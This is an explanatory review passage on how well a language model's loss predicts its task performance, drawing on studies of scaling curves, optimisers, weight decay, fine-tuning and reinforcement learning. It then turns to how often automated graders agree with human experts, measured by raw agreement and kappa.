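Researchers prefer to predict task scores from loss rather than directly from model size or computing power, because models with the same loss tend to score about the same, however they reached it. A small model trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested how far this pattern holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained models of about 420 million parameters with two very different architectures, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model), and added models released by other groups. They then changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve of score against loss or formed a new one.

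The curves had the form

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

E_val and E_task are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on the validation text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile corpus moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually made little difference, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose pretraining data for its effect on task performance and to choose everything else for efficiency.

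One group of released models lay well off the curve of models with the same data and architecture, possibly because they shared parameters between their first and last layers, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test that explanation. A more important limitation is that L_task is the loss on the correct answer, not the share of questions answered correctly. The Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, yet the formula described their loss on it just as well as their loss on other tasks. A developer could therefore accurately predict the loss of a model that cannot answer the questions.

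Qin and colleagues compared validation loss with task accuracy. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of a single corpus, Dolma 3, and extended the samples in two ways. Some models saw the same documents repeatedly, for up to 64 passes. Others also trained on paraphrases in which a small language model had rewritten each document as, for example, a table or a list of frequently asked questions. On five tasks, including reading comprehension and sentence completion, the relationship between validation loss and accuracy followed the same curve for all models, however they had been trained. This held for the tasks together and for each one separately. Small models score close to zero in mathematics, programming and trivia, so for these tasks Qin and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte on the reference answers, and again found one curve per task.

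They conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once you know the loss, how the model was trained tells you nothing more about its capability. The experiment supports this for two ways of reusing one corpus, in models of up to 600 million parameters. This result is consistent with the finding that data determine the curve, because every model learned from the same source documents. Removing duplicates changes the proportions of a corpus's contents, while repeating the whole corpus does not, which may be why only removing duplicates moved the curve.

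### Tasks that do not follow a smooth curve

Lourie and colleagues reexamined the 46 tasks on which Gadre's group had evaluated its models. The tasks came from well-known sources, and the models were trained on well-known corpora. Performance improved smoothly enough to follow the formula closely on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns.

| Pattern | Task score as the loss falls | Consequence for a forecast from small models |
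|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse | A better loss means a worse score |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction at least once | The forecast may point the wrong way |
| Noisy | Improves, with wide scatter | Single models can land far from the curve |
| Trendless | Shows no clear change | There is nothing to extrapolate |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then climbs steeply | Small models give little warning of the climb |

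The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate for all language models. It measures how often a particular kind of forecast works, which is a stricter test than whether lower loss goes with higher scores. Performance on a breakthrough task does improve, but results from small models don't predict the improvement. Still, a developer who relies on such a forecast for a new task needs evidence that the task is predictable.

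The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so models trained on different corpora have to be compared on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a corpus of web pages, with models trained on another corpus, RedPajama. They measured the loss of both groups on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When it was code, the C4 models appeared much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when the validation text was C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was code.

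The text used to measure loss can change which training corpus seems to give better task performance at a given loss. Suppose a model trained on corpus A and a model trained on corpus B both score 60 percent on a task. On web text, A's loss is 3.0 and B's is 3.2, so B seems to perform better for its loss. On code, A's loss is 2.4 and B's is 1.6, so A seems to perform better for its loss. Developers can avoid this problem by training a model on each corpus with the same budget and comparing the task scores directly, rather than using loss as a stand-in.

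Trends can also differ between research groups. Lourie and colleagues took ten tasks that Gadre's group shared with a later project by Ian Magnusson and others, and measured the loss of both groups' models on C4. The trends differed on three of the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores of Gadre's models changed direction while those of Magnusson's followed a clean curve. Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices, one of several differences that could matter. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with different shapes and amounts of noise. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models showed a trend and Magnusson's did not, but Magnusson's covered a narrower range of losses, so this is weak evidence that the relation between loss and score changed. The CommonsenseQA case is more worrying because a detail of the test format may be enough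 to make an otherwise predictable task unpredictable.

### Poor tuning as an explanation

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, is more optimistic about small models. It argues that scaling laws often fail at small sizes because researchers tune the models poorly. Lourie and colleagues tried hundreds of random combinations of *hyperparameters* (settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer chooses before training) on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They fitted a scaling law to the best results and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law for the loss. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

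Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations has about a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. With so few tries, small models will often perform worse than they could, which makes the benefit of size seem greater than it is.

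Poor tuning explains failures to predict loss from model size. Lourie and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for downstream tasks are subject to the same difficulties, but tuning is a less convincing explanation for the irregular tasks in the 2025 study, which already plots task scores against loss. If equal loss means equal capability, a badly tuned model has the same score as any other model with its higher loss, so it still falls on the same curve.

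The 2026 paper largely assumes, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same. The cited evidence is mostly about loss on correct answers, which supports the assumption less strongly than matching accuracies would. Lourie and colleagues checked accuracy on a handful of multiple-choice tasks. For each task, their models fell on a common curve, even with randomised architectures, but some curves were noisy and not all rose steadily.

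Those checks help reconcile the favourable results with the 39 percent. Models can share a single curve even if it is too irregular to extrapolate. A shared curve may be enough for a developer comparing two architectures on the same data, because the architecture that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding task score with less compute. But a shared curve doesn't guarantee that a lower loss will bring a higher score. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the premise of a shared curve no longer applies once the developer changes the data.

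Even with good tuning, forecasts far beyond the tested model sizes can be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law several times, each time using a separate sample of 128 runs at each size. The fits agreed near the data but diverged far from it, mainly because they gave very different estimates of the lowest loss the models could reach. The same uncertainty affected a comparison of two ways of placing normalisation layers in a transformer. The design that was worse at every tested size was predicted to win eventually if each design had its own fitted minimum loss, but not if the two shared a minimum. Lourie and colleagues chose the other design, which performed better near the data and was easier to tune.

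### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Researchers had earlier reported *emergent abilities* on breakthrough tasks, which seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model that improves steadily on each part of the answer can appear to improve suddenly on the task.

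Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. Raising the per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the probability that the whole answer is right from 35 percent (0.90¹⁰) to 60 percent. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 raises that probability only from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. If the per-token accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right token, the model's loss per token on the answer is L = −ln(accuracy), and the probability that the whole answer is right is e^(−10L). Gadre's formula has the same exponential form, but its x is the loss on general text.

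Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress too. Suppose the most probable wrong option has a probability of 0.35, and the probability of the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.30 during training. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.20 nats, but the model still picks the wrong option. Accuracy improves only when the correct option becomes the most probable one. This may explain why the Mamba models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed at chance while their loss fell smoothly.

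Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that scoring does not account for all of the jumps in task performance. They plotted performance against pretraining loss and found that on some tasks it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used metrics that change gradually. Developers can therefore forecast a jump from small models only if a finer metric improves before it, because a metric that stays flat gives them nothing to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with well-chosen metrics removing some of the irregularity but not all of it.

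The jump matters to an evaluator who needs complete answers, even if it results from the choice of metric. A program with one wrong token may not run, and the nine correct tokens are then of little use. The smoother metric is useful for forecasting, but evaluators still have to convert it into the score that matters. The calculation above assumed that errors are independent. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers will be entirely right at the same per-token accuracy.

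### Chemical language models: lower loss without better transfer

The relation between loss and usefulness can also depend on what caused the loss to fall. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) studied models that read molecules written as strings of symbols and learn by filling in hidden symbols. Chemists then use these models to predict properties such as whether a molecule acts against HIV. Sagawa and Kojima tested the models on 36 such tasks in two ways. *Fine-tuning* updates the whole model on labelled examples of the task, while a *linear probe* leaves the model unchanged and trains only a linear predictor on its internal representations.

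Three experiments separately varied the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the length of training. The pretraining loss fell in all three. A rank correlation between loss and performance was calculated for each task, with the sign set so that a positive value means that a lower loss goes with better predictions.

When model size varied, the correlations were mostly positive. Increasing the data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens improved performance, but further increases brought little improvement and sometimes made performance worse. When only the length of training varied, 26 of the 36 correlations for the linear probe were negative, while fine-tuned performance levelled off early. In this experiment, performance peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data, but the loss kept falling for all four passes.

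The models also became steadily better at filling in hidden symbols in the molecules from the test tasks, so unfamiliar molecules do not easily explain the result. Apparently, a model can be good at completing a molecule's notation without representing its properties in a useful way. Sagawa and Kojima tried two other measures, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on how well the training directions for the two objectives align. Neither predicted performance reliably. They recommend testing candidate checkpoints on a small labelled sample from the actual task.

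Unlike ordinary language models, these models fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. They are also small, with at most about 204 million parameters, and are tested on chemical properties that appear nowhere in the training text. The result therefore doesn't refute the shared curves that Qin and colleagues found for text. But a researcher who had compared only models of different sizes would have concluded that lower loss means better transfer, and chosen the wrong checkpoint for many tasks.

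### Scale as a common cause, and what averages hide

The same mistake is possible with any collection of models that differ greatly in scale. More parameters and more data lower the loss and tend to raise task scores, so the two measures will correlate strongly even if reducing the loss in some other way does not improve task scores.

Suppose a developer trains models of three sizes with each of two recipes and gets these results:

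| Size | Recipe A: loss | Recipe A: score | Recipe B: loss | Recipe B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.00 | 40% | 2.95 | 37% |
| Medium | 2.50 | 55% | 2.45 | 52% |
| Large | 2.00 | 70% | 1.95 | 67% |

Across all six models, the correlation between loss and score is −0.98, but at every size the recipe with the lower loss has the lower score. A developer who used loss to choose between the recipes would be wrong each time. The correlation is high because neighbouring sizes differ ten times as much in loss, and five times as much in score, as the two recipes do. Testing whether loss is a good guide to the choice of recipe requires comparing recipes at a fixed size. Controlled training experiments have produced models with equal loss and unequal quality.

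Researchers also often average scores across several tasks before comparing them with the loss, which reduces noise but can conceal a task that gets worse. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. They compared this baseline with seven versions trained on altered text, for example with some tokens replaced at random or the order reversed. All seven had lower validation loss and higher mean accuracy over five tasks than the baseline. The version with the lowest loss had the second-highest mean accuracy, and the version with the highest mean accuracy had the fourth-lowest loss.

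On PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, six of the seven models scored below the baseline. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy is 0.64 for the five-task mean but −0.36 for PIQA. Both the loss and the five-task mean would have been misleading guides for someone choosing a model to answer questions about physical objects.

The apparent improvement in the average score could be noise, and so could the PIQA result, because all eight models scored close to chance. Guessing on all five tasks would give a mean of about 40 percent, and the models scored between 41.0 and 43.3 percent. The best model beat the baseline by about 2.4 points, of which 2.0 came from COPA, a two-choice test where its score rose from 50 to 60 percent. The researchers consider the task scores too noisy to rank the methods finely.

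## Training experiments in which loss and quality come apart

Comparisons across many models mix the effect of lower loss with the effect of scale. In a controlled experiment, researchers change only one training choice, so they can check whether the model with the lower loss is also better. Developers need to know this when choosing between two versions of a model.

Researchers can also compare models that reached the same loss through different training choices. If two models both have a loss of 2.0, but one answers 60 percent of questions correctly and the other 70 percent, no formula that uses only the loss can predict both scores. One such pair refutes the idea that loss determines quality, if the gap is larger than the noise in the scores. It does not show how often developers would be wrong to rely on loss in practice, and a result for one training choice may not hold for another.

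### Three ways to reach the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues ran an early set of such experiments in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They wanted models whose loss could hardly go any lower, so they needed text with a known entropy. They generated it from a random grammar, from a simple statistical model with hidden states, and from an existing language model. They then trained small networks to fill in hidden tokens. They tested what the networks had learned mostly with linear probes, for example by recovering which grammatical symbol stood at a given place in a sentence's structure.

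They found three ways to change the probe's accuracy while the loss stayed almost the same. One was to keep training after the loss had stopped falling, which continued to raise accuracy. Another was to use a larger model, which added between 2.0 and 6.9 percentage points, depending on the text. The last was to change the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues added an objective intended to spoil performance on the later tasks without raising the loss, with these results on the grammar text:

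| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model that represents a sentence only as the correct probabilities for each hidden token. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy of the three. A model can therefore predict text as well as possible without representing its structure in a form that a linear predictor can use.

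Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to *flatness*. Many settings of a network's parameters can give the same minimal loss. Some of these minima are flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, while around others the loss rises steeply. The usual measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

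Training may favour flat minima because it uses random batches of text. Even at the lowest possible loss, the next token remains uncertain, so each batch still pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions and with a very small learning rate, these pushes gradually move the parameters towards flatter minima. This would explain why accuracy improved when training continued after the loss had levelled off. It could also explain the advantage of larger networks, because a large network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as the smaller network's.

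The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the model with ordinary training had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 percent, compared with 19.3 and 50.2 percent for the spoiled model. But Liu and colleagues changed the objective, the size and the training time, not flatness alone, so flatness could be a by-product of whatever improved the representations. They proved a direct link only for a one-layer network trained on strings of brackets, where the flattest solution counts the brackets, as the later task requires, while steeper solutions fit the same data using random features.

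The experiments show that models with the same loss can differ in usefulness. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because the loss of these models never comes close to the entropy of real text and no developer would add an objective designed to make a model worse.

### An optimiser that raises scores at the same loss

A more practical test uses an *optimiser*, the procedure that uses gradients to update a model's parameters. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed one to improve performance on new tasks without lowering the pretraining loss. They started from the observation that developers minimise the average loss over a mixture of many data sources. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is close to the best parameter setting for every source and the other is far from most of them.

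In a simplified case where every loss rises with the square of the distance from its own minimum, the expected loss on an unseen task is

$$\text{training loss} + \frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}$$

where K is the number of sources, a is the curvature, and σ² measures how widely the sources' minima are scattered. With two sources and a curvature of 1, a scatter of 0.40 adds 0.20 to the loss on a new task, and a scatter of 0.04 adds only 0.02. Two models with the same training loss of 1.60 would then have losses of 1.80 and 1.62 on the new task. The formula assumes that the new task resembles the training sources, in the sense of coming from the same distribution.

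An ordinary optimiser computes the gradients of several small batches at one parameter setting and adds them up. Nexus instead updates a temporary copy of the model after each batch, then passes the copy's total movement to AdamW, a standard optimiser, as if it were a gradient. Because each gradient comes after a step on the previous batch, the total includes a small push towards settings where the gradients of different batches point the same way. The strength of this push depends on the *inner learning rate*, which sets the size of the steps on the copy. Chen and colleagues tried four values on a model with 3 billion parameters:

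| Optimiser | Inner learning rate | Validation loss | Mean accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | none | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| Nexus | 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| Nexus | 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| Nexus | 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| Nexus | 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

A developer who chose the setting with the lowest loss would use an inner learning rate of 0.01 and lose two points of accuracy. The model with the highest loss also scored slightly above the AdamW model.

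Results varied widely between benchmarks. At the chosen setting of 0.10, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) rose from 44 to 59 percent, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. Accuracy on GPQA (difficult science questions) fell from 32.8 to 29.6 percent. When the researchers used a different learning-rate schedule, GSM8K accuracy fell by one point, but the score on a harder mathematics test rose by nine. Across both schedules and a run twice as long, mean accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.7 points and mean loss on the benchmarks fell by about 0.03 each time, while pretraining loss changed by no more than 0.004. The overall improvement is therefore more convincing than the gain on any one benchmark. The main results are hard for others to check because they rely on ByteDance's private training data.

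Chen and colleagues found no such effect for another optimiser, Muon. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised mean accuracy by 2.3 points. The curves of loss on later tasks against pretraining loss were almost the same for both optimisers. Pretraining loss would thus have been a sound guide for choosing between AdamW and Muon, but a poor one for choosing between Muon and Nexus, which performed about equally well on the benchmarks even though Muon had a clearly lower loss. Nexus also doesn't work with every optimiser, as it did worse on later tasks when combined with Muon than with AdamW.

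The Muon result agrees with the finding that many models share curves relating loss to task performance, and that changing the optimiser had little effect on those curves. Nexus shows that a new method can depart from a curve that earlier methods followed, particularly if it was designed to improve something other than the loss.

### Choosing pretraining settings by loss

Developers usually tune the settings of a pretraining run to minimise validation loss, then fine-tune the resulting model. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether this also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They varied *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and which many developers set to 0.1. They pretrained five groups of models that differed only in weight decay within each group, fine-tuned them on twelve tasks,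 and compared the results. For six reasoning tasks, the best values were:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

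In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one to fine-tune. The difference between the two may sometimes be small, since they often had neighbouring weight decay values. The evidence is stronger in the longest-trained group, where the loss was 2.609 at a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but both models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The gap between the lowest and highest loss is nearly 0.1 nats, about ten times the difference Nexus's designers consider worth highlighting.

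Han and colleagues describe the advantage as greater *plasticity*, meaning that the model learns more from further training. They suggest a possible reason, based on their finding that linear probes identified the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately in models with higher weight decay. These models may have less to learn during fine-tuning because the useful information is already easy to extract. They did not test this explanation by changing the representations directly.

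In Han and colleagues' experiments, lower loss still tended to go with better results, and a weight decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining. Each group contained at most ten models, too few to estimate the correlation well, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues suggest that a much lower loss may matter more than plasticity in very large or very long runs.

Networks of different shapes can also differ in training loss but score about the same on benchmarks. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two transformers of about 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 128 wide layers and the other 512 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but an average score of 52.2 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for the deep model.

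This is a near tie, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the model with the lower loss was worse, but the two models had different strengths. The wide model led on eight benchmarks, including two that involve continuing a passage of text, while the deep model did better on school mathematics (38.1 against 35.3 percent) and broad knowledge questions (52.9 against 51.5). A developer who used loss to choose a model for mathematics would have picked the weaker one. Chen and Wei also trained the deep model at twice the peak learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape.

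They report a second mismatch between two 512-layer models trained at the same learning rate. The standard design had a slightly lower training loss than KEEL, their new design, but also a lower average score (49.5 against 50.5). At the two higher learning rates they tried, KEEL led by more than three points. The small difference in loss seems to have been a poor guide to which architecture had more potential.

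### Loss as a checkpoint selector in fine-tuning

Choosing among fine-tuned models is an easier test for the loss, because the candidates usually start from the same model and learn from the same examples. The largest recent test is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), from Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. The researchers fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on four customer datasets covering security, leasing, customer support and documentation. They tried many learning rates and batch sizes. Some runs updated the whole model, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

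For each run, the researchers measured the loss on 200 held-out examples per dataset. GPT-5.5 then graded the run's answers to the same prompts, using the customer's evaluation for that task. The researchers excluded four runs that produced endless text, which left 220. With the model, dataset and method fixed, runs with lower loss tended to have higher judged quality. The Spearman rank correlation between loss and judged quality ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3 to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from best to worst judged quality.

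If the losses and scores are roughly normally distributed, the run with the lower loss is the better of a random pair about 85 percent of the time at a correlation of −0.88, but only about 63 percent of the time at −0.38, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Loss was also less useful for comparing runs with similar losses. Two of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset showed no useful relation between loss and quality, with a correlation of +0.13, and in both the eight runs had very similar losses. The sweep deliberately included learning rates that were far too high or too low, and those runs are easy to identify by their loss. This doesn't show that loss can be used to choose the best of several well-tuned runs.

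#### Comparisons between model families

O'Neill and colleagues also tested nine models before fine-tuning, six from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama. Within each family, models with lower loss scored higher on every dataset. Across both families, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35, although the models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, a range that would normally produce a strong correlation. On some datasets, the Llama models had lower losses than Qwen3 models of similar size but received lower scores from the judges.

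Part of this mismatch may come from the two families' different tokenizers, which make their losses per token hard to compare. The result is also imprecise because it includes only three Llama models. Either way, a developer could not have used the reported losses to choose between the families.

#### What the judges' scores can show

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that selecting by loss is sound within a fixed recipe. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured quality by a language model judge's scores. They say that the customers validated the evaluations, but the correlations compare loss with the judge's scores, not with expert ratings. If the judge doesn't detect a certain kind of error, lower loss could go with higher scores even if that error became more common.

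Baseten's method of making the training data also favours the result. A model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the answer until it passed. Baseten later used the same evaluation to measure the quality of the fine-tuned models. A low loss on this data means a fine-tuned model gives high probability to answers the evaluator has already approved, so one would expect the evaluator to approve of the fine-tuned model's answers too.

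The relation between loss and quality could be much weaker on ordinary data, where a model also lowers its loss by learning mistakes in the examples, such as an outdated refund policy. The Baseten datasets were designed to have no such mistakes that the judge could detect. The study shows that loss can be used to select good runs when the examples already meet the evaluator's standard, but it doesn't show how well this works when they don't.

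#### A second look at flatness

O'Neill and colleagues also used the sweep to test whether flatness explains differences in quality that loss does not. Among the nine original models, flatter ones scored much better, with a correlation of −0.90 between the curvature measure and judged quality. But scale was again a common cause, this time of flatness and quality. Larger models were also flatter, and controlling for size shrank the correlation to about −0.15.

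Among fine-tuned runs, flatness predicted judged quality less well than loss did, and for full fine-tuning of Llama, flatter runs tended to score lower. When two runs' losses differed by less than 0.01 nats, the flatter run scored higher in 57 to 77 percent of pairs. Flatness may therefore contain some information about quality on the training task, but too little to be useful for choosing between runs.

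Curvature was more closely related than loss to how well a model kept its general ability to follow instructions. Across eight checkpoints, four trained with AdamW and four with Muon, scores on a general instruction-following test had a correlation of −0.71 with curvature and −0.36 with loss. On each of the four datasets, the Muon checkpoint was flatter and scored higher than the AdamW one. Because the checkpoints formed four pairs that differed in optimiser, any other property that Muon changes could produce the same pattern. The result fits Liu and colleagues' original claim about transfer to new tasks, but it does not establish that flatness causes the transfer.

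### When reinforcement learning comes next

Language models are often fine-tuned and then trained further with reinforcement learning, and the best model after the first stage may not be the best after the second. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models this way on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured their accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after each stage. For models based on Llama 3 8B, the scores after fine-tuning explained 43 percent of the variation in the scores after reinforcement learning.

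Extra training on the same examples accounts for some of the mismatch. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores after fine-tuning kept improving for up to four passes through the data, or *epochs*, but the final scores, measured after reinforcement learning, stopped improving after two. Eight epochs took four times as much computation as two and gave a better score before reinforcement learning but a worse one after it. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. It quickly raised the score after fine-tuning, but the final score was worse than with solutions of random length.

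Over these extra epochs, the loss on held-out solutions rose while accuracy improved. Human ratings of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI developed in 2022, reportedly also kept improving after its validation loss began to rise, so stopping at the lowest loss would have missed that improvement. In the Baseten sweep, by contrast, judged quality did not improve beyond about two epochs and general instruction-following got worse, so ignoring a rising loss is not always safe.

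For predicting the result of reinforcement learning, however, Kang and colleagues found that the held-out loss was a better guide than accuracy. Another good predictor was Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If a model produces n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for k samples is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

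averaged over problems. With 4 correct answers out of 256, the chance of success in one attempt is 1.6 percent, but Pass@64 is about 69 percent.

Reinforcement learning can make such rare successes common, but it has nothing to reinforce if every sampled answer is wrong. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while a second solves each problem 30 percent of the time. The first has higher accuracy, 50 percent against 30, but the second has a Pass@64 of almost 100 percent and more room to improve. This is why coverage, which a low loss can partly guarantee, matters in practice.

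Kang and colleagues used each measure to predict which fine-tuned models would finish best. The rank correlations between predicted and actual final scores were:

| Measure after fine-tuning | Llama, varying epochs and amount of data | Mistral, varying epochs and amount of data | Llama, varying the choice of examples | Mistral, varying the choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
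| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The loss is not applicable in the last two columns because each set of examples had its own validation text, and losses on different texts cannot be compared.

These correlations may be somewhat optimistic. Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each setting and reported the best result, which a developer with a budget for one run may not match. They also left a third model, Qwen3 4B, out of the prediction tests because its final scores were nearly the same however they had fine-tuned it. The results cover only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm, but they suggest that the loss can be a poor measure of a checkpoint's current accuracy and still be a good measure of its value as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

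### Which losses a developer can compare

These experiments support comparing losses only between runs that share their data, model family and training method. In the Baseten sweep, the choice of dataset accounted for 56 to 87 percent of the variance in final loss, while learning rate and batch size each accounted for no more than 7 percent. When two runs use different datasets, the difference in their losses is therefore mostly due to the data.

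"Method" has to include the optimiser, the weight decay and the shape of the network, since any of these can affect a model's quality at a given loss. It also has to include the number of epochs, unless the developer knows whether reinforcement learning will follow. The evidence for selecting by loss is strongest for learning rate and batch size in fine-tuning, but that evidence comes from a judge's scores on data that the judge had approved.

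Following the rule makes a comparison fair but doesn't make small differences meaningful. Among otherwise identical runs, a developer can use the loss to discard those that clearly failed, then choose among the rest by testing them on the actual task. If the models will be trained further, the developer should test them after at least a short trial of the next stage, or use a measure such as Pass@64 that predicts the results of that stage.

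## How often automated graders agree with human experts

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated graders and humans agreed more than 80 percent of the time on which chatbot answer was better. Researchers have since tested automated graders on harder material, including mathematical proofs and legal reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, agreement between graders and experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent.

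Researchers measure agreement by having people grade a sample of model outputs without seeing the automated grades, then comparing the two sets of grades. If at least two people grade each output independently, they can also check whether the automated grades differ from the human grades more than the human grades differ from one another.

### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs that receive the same verdict from both graders. It depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose an expert and an automated grader each pass 90 percent of 1,000 answers and agree on 85 percent of them:

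| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 825 | 75 | 900 |
| Expert fails | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two graders who passed 90 percent of answers at random would both pass 81 percent and both fail 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement p_o exceeds the chance agreement p_e, as a share of the largest possible excess:

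$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common convention calls values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". The low kappa here reflects a real defect, because the grader passes 75 of the 100 answers that the expert fails. A grader that passed every answer would have a higher raw agreement of 90 percent but a kappa of 0.

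Kappa can also be low despite good agreement when one verdict is rare. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three law students whether each of four steps of legal reasoning appeared in a model's analysis. All three agreed in 229 of 240 cases, and pairs of students agreed 97 percent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which handles several raters, was only 0.14. The steps were nearly always present, so the agreement expected by chance was almost as high as the actual agreement. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two people labelled 228 fraud reports, and the two categories with the lowest kappas each had fewer than 30 positive cases. An evaluator therefore needs to know the raw agreement, the kappa and how often the grader errs in each direction.

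For scores on a scale, *weighted kappa* counts near misses as partial agreement. With quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters.

### Agreement on answers and the ranking of systems

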